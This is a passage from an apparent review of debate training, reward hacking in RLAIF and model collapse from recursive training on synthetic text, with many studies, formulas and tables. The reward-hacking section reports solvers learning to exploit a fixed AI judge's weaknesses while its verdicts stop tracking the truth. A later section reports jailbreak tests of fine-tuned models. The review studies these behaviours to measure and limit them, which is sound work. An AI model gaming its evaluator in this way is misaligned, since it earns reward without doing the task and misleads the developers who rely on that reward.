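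At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side. Each speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed. A variant of DPO turned the two rewards into a target preference between the speeches. If one speech led to an average confidence of 70% and the other to 50%, the target was an 80% preference for the first.

After this training, the judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often. Training a model to persuade the judge with no opponent, which is called consultancy, did not improve the judge's accuracy. Rebuttal seems to have mattered little, since the judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% when it read speeches for both sides by models that never saw each other's arguments. With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time.

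Both speeches in a training pair defend the same answer, so this method teaches the model to argue better for whichever side it is given, but not to prefer the true answer.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argue for and against an answer, with no reward for winning. They then trained four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on true labels, with the debate transcripts as extra input, and used the copies' averaged predictions as labels to train the larger model. On science questions, the larger model scored 92.6%, against 91.5% using labels from a small model trained without the transcripts and 93.4% using true labels.

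The researchers also report that, on a set of human preferences, their method closed 70% of the gap between the small model and the true-label result. But that gap ran only from 48.8% to 50.8%, on a task where guessing scores 50%, so the 70% figure provides almost no evidence about contested judgments.

### Debate as a defence against reward hacking

Kenton and colleagues let the solver choose its own answer, so training a model to win debates can also make it more accurate. They used competition mathematics problems and held back half for testing. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The trained model started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

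The solver and the critic shared one set of weights, and the judge's eight votes determined each one's share of the reward. The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the same judge reads only the solution, and with training on the true answers.

Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the task better. To detect it, Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts still tracked the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

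$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.63. If it later accepts 69 of the right solutions and 26 of the wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.25. But the share of solutions it accepts rises from 75% to 95%, so a developer who tracked only the reward would see an improvement.

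That is roughly what happened without a critic. The reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The table gives the highest accuracy on held-out problems.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
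| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and true answers, though that is only two points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The figures also come from only three runs without debate, four with debate, and one with true answers.

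The lasting accuracy matters more than the two points. As with majority-vote training, a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training, but the timing is much less important if accuracy stays near its peak.

Several further experiments help to explain the result:

- **Less data.** Training on a fifth of the problems made reward hacking start sooner. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one, so a model needs fewer examples to learn the weaknesses.
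- **A weaker judge.** When the judge could not reason before answering, its verdicts stayed most reliable if the solver could also reply to the critique. With the normal judge, a reply added nothing.
- **Comparing solutions.** Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than asking it about one.
- **Bad instructions.** When the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode it, and accuracy reached a similar peak.

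Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses instead of arguing better. Kenton and colleagues think this will probably happen by default unless the developer restricts the players. They capped critiques at 50 to 150 words because, in preliminary runs without a cap, the critic came to win on almost every problem. The cap may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

The researchers also trained critics separately with the true answers. One learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but another, rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, improved only slowly. Knowing the right verdict was evidently easier than getting the judge to accept it, which is relevant to the assumption about honesty.

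In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the study of the same title, Kenton and colleagues explain that a deployed model would give only the solver's first answer, so they accept that the critic may lie as long as its attacks make the solver more accurate. But the solver and critic share weights, so the deployed model would also have practised arguing against correct solutions. The researchers leave effects on sycophancy and deception to future work, so it is unknown whether this practice carries over to conversations with users.

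### When a critique improves a verdict

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a critic makes a weak judge's labels more accurate, which is a precondition for training on them. The study itself trained no models. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and the critic, a copy of the solver, decided whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was right. The main baseline was consultancy in which the solver defends its own answer.

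They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If a solver is right 61% of the time, a judge that accepts all its solutions would have 61% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. One gain fell from 14 to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions, which matters because accepting them during training rewards bad reasoning.

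In June, the researchers' update *When does debate help a weak judge?* added mathematics problems. The table shows macro-F1 for all eight combinations of models and tasks. The column for the solution alone most closely matches the baseline that Kenton and colleagues used.

| Solver and judge | Task | Solution alone | Solution and defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
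| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6, 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, 35B | Maths | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss 120B, 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| gpt-oss 120B, 20B | Maths | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
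| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Maths | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues report five cases in which debate beat consultancy, where the solver defends its solution to the judge. One was gpt-oss judging mathematics. But gpt-oss did just as well when it read only the solution, so debate appeared to help only because consultancy made the judge worse. Debate was clearly better than the solution alone in four cases, and in all four a single critique worked about as well as a full debate.

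The researchers say a gain requires a critic that is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checks the critique instead of summarising it. In the correct verdicts reviewed for the May study, the judges that benefited did their own checking at least 91% of the time when there was a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in only 16% to 31% of cases with a critic, compared with 67% to 82% without one.

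Even judges that check may rely heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, or the share of cases it labels correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Harder questions explain some of this drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is often rubber-stamping the critic. That does little harm when the critic has no reason to mislead, as in these experiments. A commenter on the update objected that this is not adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed. Their results are better evidence for asking for a second opinion than for rewarding models for opposing each other.

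Whether the critic needs training is also unsettled. Arcadia Alignment (*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, 2026) imitated training by drawing many solutions and critiques from fixed models and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic usually made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting stronger critiques made almost no further difference. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. A likely reason is that the solver can adapt to a fixed critic over a long training run, but not when existing solutions are only being selected. The main Arcadia experiments also used only 28 questions.

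### Human judges, model judges and panels

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people and models as judges, again without training any model. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

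| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are too large to attribute to chance. People who heard from a single consultant did not improve (51.3% to 48.8%).

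After the debate, every model except Gemma was far more accurate than the human judges, though the title could suggest the opposite. The models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to gain from the debate. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also gave models a true or false general belief in the prompt. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told models both to hold the belief and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so the test partly measures how a model handles conflicting instructions.

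Having a panel of people vote after a debate, which might correct individual mistakes, improved accuracy only a little. Individuals in the combined data were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 62.5% for a majority vote and 65.3% for a vote weighted by confidence. Discussing the question afterwards did not improve accuracy.

The researchers built panels of three or seven model judges, some with true beliefs and some with false ones. Voting among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly improve accuracy, and seven judges were no better than three. Requiring the copies to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right. In panels of three that did not have to agree, 25.8% of minority judges with a true belief abandoned the right answer, while 17.7% of those with a false belief adopted it.

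Mixed panels did better. In groups of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were more likely to move towards the truth than away from it. The judges also had different demographic personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the improvement. Kenton and colleagues took all eight votes from one model, which makes the reward less noisy but cannot correct the model's consistent mistakes.

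These results are compatible with the benefits of debate training. Even if debate doesn't make a judge's first verdicts more accurate, it can slow the decline in the judge's accuracy as the solver learns what the judge accepts. Carro and colleagues did not test this, because their debaters never learned from the verdicts. Their results do give a reason to have people audit some of the debates, since people can hardly judge as many as reinforcement learning needs.

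### The range of arguments

None of these studies measured whether training on verdicts changes the range of arguments or opinions a model expresses. Kenton and colleagues read transcripts and described the critic's main strategies, but they did not count how many different objections it raised. Arnesen and colleagues came closest by measuring quotation. Their trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training, while 98% of the quoted material in the trained consultants' second speeches had already appeared in their first. This suggests that an opponent discourages repetition within a debate, but a debater could quote more and still make the same kind of argument every time.

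The rules of the debate would probably affect diversity on contested questions. If a developer assigns sides, as Arnesen and colleagues did, the model keeps practising both sides of a question, such as whether to lower speed limits. If the solver picks its own position, as in Kenton and colleagues' method, it is rewarded most for the position the judge accepts most readily. Without a correct answer to counter this incentive, the model could adopt the judge's leanings.

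*Argument Collapse* (2026) shows how researchers could test for such a change. It extracts the main argument from each essay on a question, such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, and counts how often the same argument recurs. Models given only the question kept repeating one main argument. When asked for more variety on the cleanliness question, they recovered some of the other arguments people had made, but rarely the more distinctive ones. Researchers could apply the same count to debaters' speeches before and after training, separately for each side, to see whether training on a judge's verdicts reduces the variety of arguments for a position or leads debaters to drop the position altogether.

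## Repeated training on model output and the loss of diversity

When a developer repeatedly trains a model on its own debates, each version learns only from what the previous one wrote. A view can disappear from the debates by chance or because the developer's filter removes it.

### Chance and selection

Suppose 10% of a model's replies favour lower speed limits and 90% favour the current ones. One measure of diversity is the chance that two random replies express different views, which here is 0.18. The developer samples $n$ replies and trains the next model on all of them, without any filter. If each new model exactly reproduces the proportions in its sample, expected diversity after $t$ generations is

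$$H_t = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

Two replies from the new model correspond to two random picks from the $n$ replies in its training sample. With probability $1/n$, both picks are the same training reply, so the two replies must agree. Otherwise, they are as likely to differ as two replies from the old model. Diversity, measured as the chance that two replies differ, therefore falls from 0.18 to about 0.11 in ten generations with 20 training replies per generation, but only to 0.179 with 2,000.

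Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, takes the formula from population genetics, where it describes how small populations lose rare gene variants. The process is not biased against the minority view, so its expected share stays at 10%. But the first sample of 20 has a 12% chance of leaving it out, and a view missing from one generation cannot return in the next. Every run eventually ends with only one view. In 10% of runs this is the minority view, because, as Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, the probability that an outcome is the only one left equals its starting share.

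Selection removes a minority view much faster than chance does. If the developer keeps only the majority view among the 20 replies, the minority view needs at least 11 of them to survive. The chance of that is less than one in a million, so the view almost certainly disappears from the training text in one step. A real model would still produce it for a while, as in the earlier example, where a view fell from 30% to 8% in two rounds. Larger samples slow the loss by chance but make the loss by majority vote more certain.

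*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) measured both kinds of loss with a simple language model that predicts each word from the two before it. The first generation learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each later generation learned from a new collection of text that included output from the previous one. The table shows the results after twelve generations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human text.

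| Training text in each generation | Rare words left | Perplexity, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Model output, unfiltered | 20% | 7.7 times |
| Model output, random half | 20% | 7.7 times |
| Model output most likely under the model itself | 24% | 7.9 times |
| Model output most likely by reference to separate human text | 2% | 11.2 times |
| Model output chosen to favour rare words | 56% | 12.3 times |
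| 10% new human text, the rest model output | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 50% new human text, the rest model output | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All text from every earlier generation | 100% | 1.3 times |

A calculation that included only random sampling predicted the share of rare words to within three percentage points in every unfiltered run with a fixed share of human text. So in this model, the loss of rare words without filtering is due to chance. Selecting output that resembled human text left almost no rare words, probably because the most typical sentences contain few of them. Le compares such filters to people who copy whatever is most common around them. A majority vote is a filter of this kind. A filter that favoured rare words kept more of them but made the model even worse at predicting human text.

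*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves, for a similar family of simple models, that whether selection narrows a text collection depends on what the filter rewards. When everything the models generate is published, the collection settles into text that a model with a short memory could have written. Filters that select for quality, correctness or novelty can preserve longer-range structure. Riis also points out that polished results are easier to imitate, but someone learning to debug a program or search for a proof needs to see failed attempts as well. A developer who keeps only the winning solutions from a debate gets text that is easier to imitate but loses the failed attempts in the transcript.

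### The history of model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues made the term "model collapse" widely known with a 2024 study of what would happen to later versions of GPT if each one learned from text by its predecessors. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the findings, models first under-represent rare patterns while their average performance still looks stable. Later their output narrows and becomes less accurate, and in extreme cases it turns into nonsense. Shumailov and colleagues identified three sources of error: each sample is limited in size, a model may be unable to represent the real distribution of text, and training may fail to find the best version the model could represent.

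Le repeated the experiment on Wikipedia text with OPT-125m, a small model that Shumailov and colleagues had also used. After ten generations of training on its own output, the model's perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102. It kept 59% of the rare words, more than the 33% expected from sampling alone, probably because each generation started from the original pretrained model, which had already seen those words. Restarting from the original model therefore gives some protection against losing rare words that continuing to train the latest version may not.

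Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues questioned these experiments' assumption that each generation's text replaces everything before it. They kept the real data and added each new batch of synthetic data to it, so the share of human text shrank but none of it was removed. Liu and Han (2026) report in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* that accumulating data this way avoids collapse, and Le's last row is consistent with this, at least for rare words.

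Later work found limits to this result. Liu and Han cite a 2025 study by Kazdan and colleagues in which quality declined slowly when each generation trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, as a developer with a limited budget might do. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, add that even full accumulation works only under certain mathematical conditions, and that stability depends on how good the first model was and how the amount of training data changes over time.

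Some of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict. It argues that researchers and journalists have oversimplified a complicated set of results into a threat, and have neglected specific harms that are more likely.

Whether the speed-limit example counts as collapse depends on the definition. The minority view keeps its 10% share on average over many runs, but in each run one of the two views eventually disappears. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging single runs, because a developer of a large model can afford only one. Other researchers define collapse by a model's error. That makes sense for arithmetic, but a model could predict most human text well and still have lost a minority opinion. A study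 that reports that a method prevents collapse may therefore not have measured diversity.

### How much human text is enough

Gilestro calculates how much diversity survives if the developer adds $m$ new pieces of real data to the $n$ synthetic ones in every generation. Diversity no longer falls to zero. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, it settles near

$$H^{*}\cdot\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

where $H^{*}$ is the diversity of the real data. The size of the synthetic sample does not appear in this formula, so what matters is the number of human texts and not their share. One per generation preserves two thirds of the original diversity, and ten preserve 95%. In the speed-limit example with 20 synthetic replies, one human reply per generation would hold diversity at about 0.12 indefinitely, and ten would hold it at about 0.17.

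Adding human text is more likely to preserve common views than rare ones. If one person in 10,000 holds a view, a batch of 10,000 human replies has only a 63% chance of including it. The human text also has to be about the right subject. Human opinions about speed limits, for example, would not protect a minority view on euthanasia. Gilestro tested this by splitting 1,000 items into ten topics. About half of one topic's rare items survived when all the real data was used on that topic, but only 7% of rare items survived when the same amount was spread over all ten.

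These formulas assume that a model copies the proportions in its training data exactly, but neural networks did not. Some of Gilestro's networks assigned probability to items they had never seen, which slowed the loss of diversity, while an image model exaggerated whatever was most common. When trained only on its own output, the image model went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. It needed about 10% real data to keep all thirty, twice the share that preserved most of the diversity in the simulation that copied proportions exactly.

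Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, find that the share of fresh data does matter for another kind of loss in models that generate images from noise. If a fraction $\alpha$ of each generation's training data is real, an error made $m$ generations ago shrinks to $(1-\alpha)^{2m}$ of its original size. After ten generations, 12% of the error remains with 10% real data, compared with about a millionth with 50%. The two results are compatible, because a few human texts can restore a lost view, but diluting the errors a model makes in learning takes a larger share.

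Human text also keeps a model up to date. Le trained models on 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed from one model generation to the next. The faster the facts changed, the more often the models gave outdated answers. Models that inherited their predecessor's weights, instead of starting afresh, recalled more when the facts stayed fixed and gave more outdated answers when they changed. Public opinion changes too, so a model trained repeatedly on its own consensus could preserve a balance of views that people no longer hold. New human text may also become scarcer because, as Le points out, people who can ask a model have less reason to find things out and write them down.

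Changing the training objective can let models train repeatedly on more synthetic text before they collapse. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) observed that models assign unusually high probabilities to text they generated themselves. Their method skips every token to which the model already assigns a probability above a threshold, such as 90%. Models trained this way could take in more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. By contrast, majority-vote training reinforces the answers a model already gives most often.

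In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two models with 7 billion parameters on their own output for ten generations. Compositionality, the extent to which a language builds complex meanings out of reusable parts, rose at first and then fell. A developer who had stopped measuring after the first few generations would have concluded that the training was working. Filtering the text by success at a task sustained compositionality, while discarding text at random did not.

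### Models that learn from one another

In practice, a model often learns from text produced by several other models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. In their framework, a stable source is one that never changes, such as a body of human text or a model that nobody retrains.

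Suppose Anna's model learns from two stable sources, and Ben's model learns only from Anna's. Carla's model learns only from its own output, and David's learns from Carla's and from a stable source. According to Wu and colleagues, Anna's and Ben's models remain accurate however long the process continues. Ben's model trains on no human text, but it receives reliable information through Anna's. Carla's and David's models both collapse. David's collapses despite its stable source because it keeps learning from the errors in Carla's output.

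A member of a debating panel that trains only on its own output could therefore spoil the training data for the others. A student that learns from fixed teachers is in the same position as Anna's model. However, the proofs cover linear regression and related statistical methods. They define collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would produce, and do not cover the range of opinions.

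In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether repeated training on model output works better with one model or several. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each of ten rounds, the copies wrote new text, and the researchers shuffled it and divided it among the copies again. A single model did best for the first few rounds because it had the most text to learn from, but then it deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, four models had the lowest average perplexity. The group of sixteen started badly but improved. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, sixteen copies did best.

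Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real text helped the single model most but hardly changed which number of models was best. Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text it wrote itself, whereas another model's text may contain something new. This resembles the argument for training debaters separately. However, the experiment measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia, so it doesn't show that the groups expressed more views.

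Having several models does not help much if they have all lost the same things. Gilestro gives a formula for the chance that at least one of $N$ models still has a rare item, when each has it with probability $a$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$:

$$\rho a+(1-\rho)\left(1-(1-a)^N\right)$$

If $a$ is 0.3, the chance that at least one of five independent models retains the item is 83%. If the models have a correlation of 0.7, the chance falls to 46%. The benefit also depends on how the developer combines the models. Gilestro found that training a new model on the average of its parents' output cancels the benefit of having several parents. A view that appears in 10% of one model's replies and in none of the replies from the other four makes up 2% of the pooled text, and a majority vote among the five models would remove it.

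Liu and Han examined what happens when one model supplies most of the text. Eight open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters wrote a shared pool of 2,100 texts and trained on it. They repeated this for five generations, starting from their original weights each time. When all eight contributed equally, their writing changed in the same direction. Common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand, and the later part of a text often turned into a string of loosely related words. None of the models began to repeat itself, so a count of distinct phrases would not have shown the decline.

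Drawing 90% of the pool from one model, Phi-2, mainly slowed the models' shared drift, by about two and a half generations, and did not pull the other models towards Phi-2's style. Filling half of the pool with human writing also slowed the drift, leaving the models 1.7 generations behind those trained on a similar pool without human text, but they continued in the same direction.

The differences between the eight models shrank by about four fifths when measured with one program for comparing texts, but hardly changed when measured with another.

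### One reward, applied many times

Sampling loss does not favour any view over another, but selection by preference does. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses the effect of such selection over many rounds of training, using the way people use image generators as its example. A user typically gets four images and enlarges one. If only the enlarged images enter a dataset, the next model learns from the users' choices, even though nobody intended to train it on preferences.

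In their model, a user sees $K$ outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the output's reward. When $K$ is large, a round of selection and training changes the probability of an output from $p_t(x)$ to

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Each round of filtering and retraining makes outputs with an above-average value of $e^{r}$ more likely and the others less likely. This is the same update as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and $t$ rounds have the same effect as one optimisation with penalty strength $1/t$. A developer who repeatedly filters and retrains therefore weakens the effective penalty with each round, even without using reinforcement learning.

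Small preferences add up over repeated rounds. If two statements about speed limits start with equal shares of the output and raters score them 1.0 and 0.8, the preferred statement has 88% of the output after ten rounds and 98% after twenty. The process is slower when users choose between fewer candidates. With two candidates, no output can more than double its share in a round.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises in every round until all the model's outputs earn the same reward. The final model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as at the start. If the majority answer to a maths problem is 595, every solution that reaches it gets the same reward, whether it uses algebra or counting, so selection does not favour either method. Only chance and imperfect training would reduce the variety of methods. On a contested question,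 however, the majority label is itself an opinion, so the same process removes all the others.

Mixing in real data prevents this loss of diversity. If half of each generation's training data is a fixed set of human replies, a view found in 10% of those replies always makes up at least 5% of the training data, however much the raters dislike it. The average reward is still higher than in the human data, so the model can improve without losing the view.

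The theory assumes that each new model learns its training distribution perfectly and that the reward never changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the second assumption and lets users' preferences change along with the model. It lists preference drift and diversity collapse as risks. This is relevant to consensus training when the judges are models that the developer keeps updating.

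### Two preferences instead of one

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that a loop can preserve diversity without real data if the raters disagree. Each time the program selects a training text, it uses reward $r_1$ with probability $q$ and reward $r_2$ otherwise. With many candidates to choose from, the update is

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]}+(1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right)$$

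As a text favoured by $r_2$ becomes rare, the average of $e^{r_2}$ falls. The second fraction then gives that text a larger boost, which can stop it from disappearing.

Averaging the two rewards first would not have this effect, because an average is a single reward. In the earlier example, three people rate one statement 7, 7 and 2 and another 5, 5 and 5. The first has the higher average, so repeated selection by average rating would eventually leave only that statement. If the program instead picked one person at random for each training text and used that person's ratings, the shares would settle at about 65% for the first statement and 35% for the second. A system that chooses drafts by average predicted agreement, as Bakker and colleagues' did, would also reduce diversity if a developer repeatedly trained the model on the chosen drafts.

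The proof assumes that the rewards are bounded and that the texts scoring within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the top for one reward do not overlap with those for the other. It also assumes that the original model already produces some of each, and that all other texts lose probability in every round. Because of this last assumption, two preferences preserve only these two sets of texts, not diversity in general. If some raters want all speed limits kept and the rest want all of them lowered, the view that limits should be lowered only in towns may score near the top for neither group and so disappear.

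The raters must also disagree strongly enough. Let $\Delta_1$ be roughly how much worse $r_1$ scores the texts that $r_2$ favours than its own favourites, and let $\Delta_2$ be the reverse. Falahati and colleagues define the leakage between the regions as

$$\kappa_i=e^{-(\Delta_i-2\varepsilon)}$$

If the share of text in the first region settles at a value $a$, and both leakages are below 1, then

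$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1}\;\le\;a\;\le\;\frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}$$

As leakage goes to zero, both limits approach $q$. The second view is guaranteed to survive if its weight, $1-q$, is greater than $\kappa_2$. To meet this condition, a group with 10% of the weight must rate the majority's text at least 2.3 points, plus a small margin, below its own.

With only two statements, A and B, if 90% of selections favour A by 3 points and 10% favour B by 3 points, B settles at about 6% of the output. If both preferences are only 2 points, B disappears. The minority therefore keeps a share only if it rejects the majority's statement rather than tolerating it. Consensus statements are meant to be tolerable to everyone, so filtering for them could weaken this protection for minority views.

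Falahati and colleagues connect the result to Nash bargaining, a theory of how two parties with different interests might divide a gain. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the output comes from the first region and the rest from the second. Each side's gain is measured from its worst case, in which the other side gets everything. The weighted Nash solution maximises

$$(\text{first side's gain})^{q}\,(\text{second side's gain})^{1-q}$$

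The first gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the second to $1-\alpha$, so the product is greatest at $\alpha=q$. The training loop approaches the same share when leakage is negligible. The bargain is fair only if $q$ is fair, and the developer chooses $q$. The solution also divides the output between two existing kinds of text, and does not involve finding a statement that both sides would accept.

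Their experiments support the main idea more than the exact prediction. They retrained an image model under rewards that each favoured one of ten classes, such as aeroplanes. With one reward, nearly all the images ended up in a single class. Two equally weighted rewards preserved much more variety, and five preserved more still, with better image quality. The theory predicts that weights of 30% and 70% will produce a 30–70 split if leakage is small, but in the experiment nearly all the images again fell into one class. Whatever the cause, the preference with 30% of the weight was almost lost.

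Another experiment tested text, using GPT-2 and two preferences about answer length. Answer lengths stayed more varied when the two preferred lengths were further apart. Length is easy to measure, but this result is weak evidence about whether two political views would both survive.

For consensus filtering, the theory suggests that a developer who wants to keep several views should let different raters choose different training texts instead of combining their ratings into one score or vote. This would be a poor method for questions with a right answer, because it would also preserve the wrong answers that some raters favour.

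### Text from several source models

A developer can also use several models to write the training data. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had models answer about 15,000 questions that already had answers written by people. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers from one Llama model, a mixture of answers from four models, or the human answers.

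The table compares results for source models in the same size group as the model being trained. Unpredictability is the perplexity that the original Llama assigns to the trained model's answers. Self-preference is how much more the model favours its own family's summaries of news articles than other summaries.

| Source of training answers | Unpredictability, 8B | Unpredictability, 70B | Self-preference, 8B | Self-preference, 70B |
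|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One model | 1.26 | 1.15 | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.159 | 0.126 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 | −0.013 | 0.060 |

Training Llama on answers from one model made it slightly more predictable, while training it on answers from four made it slightly less so. Models trained on four sources were also better at predicting human answers than the original models or those trained on one source. Schaffelder and Gatt reasonably conclude that using several sources can mitigate the loss of diversity, but moving from one source to four closed less than a tenth of the gap in unpredictability between one source and human text.

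The gain may also be mostly in wording. The synthetic answers used a smaller vocabulary than the human ones but were almost as diverse in meaning (0.95 compared with 0.97). Most of the questions did not ask for opinions, so there was little room for disagreement. The researchers trained each model only once, so the study shows the effect of changing sources in one step, but not whether the benefit lasts over generations.

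The lower self-preference could matter for debate training, where a model often judges text written by related models. Human answers almost eliminated this bias in the 8B model, and four sources reduced it slightly more than one did.

The effect on safety was less consistent. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the trained models harmful requests combined with jailbreak prompts and looked for answers that were both harmful and well written. For the 8B model, the version trained on one small source produced 36% of these answers, compared with the 25% expected from an even split among the four versions in the table. For the 70B model, training on a mixture was riskier when the source models were larger, but training on a single source was less risky when that source was medium-sized rather than small. The researchers suggest that large models each have their own way of refusing, and that a model trained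 on a mixture of them learns no clear rule. They did not test this explanation, and they used only the 70B Llama itself to rate how harmful the answers were.

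## Whether trained models' opinions become more alike

Training on text from several models can preserve a range of opinions only if those models start with different opinions. Whether they do, and whether training makes them more alike, depends partly on how researchers measure an opinion.

### Three measures of opinion

Suppose a model answers a question about speed limits 100 times. Ninety replies favour the current limits and ten favour lower ones. The entropy of these answers is

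$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of replies that express opinion $k$. Entropy is 0 if every reply expresses the same opinion, 1 bit if two opinions are equally common, and 0.47 bits in this example. Someone has to sort the replies into opinions first, and the sorting affects the result. If "lower limits, but only in towns" counts as a separate opinion, entropy can rise although the replies are the same.

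Average similarity compares the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the texts' meanings, and requires no sorting. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

Neither measure shows whether a model's opinions resemble people's. A model with ten replies for the current limits and ninety for lower ones would also have an entropy of 0.47 bits. The distance from a human survey separates the two cases:

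$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

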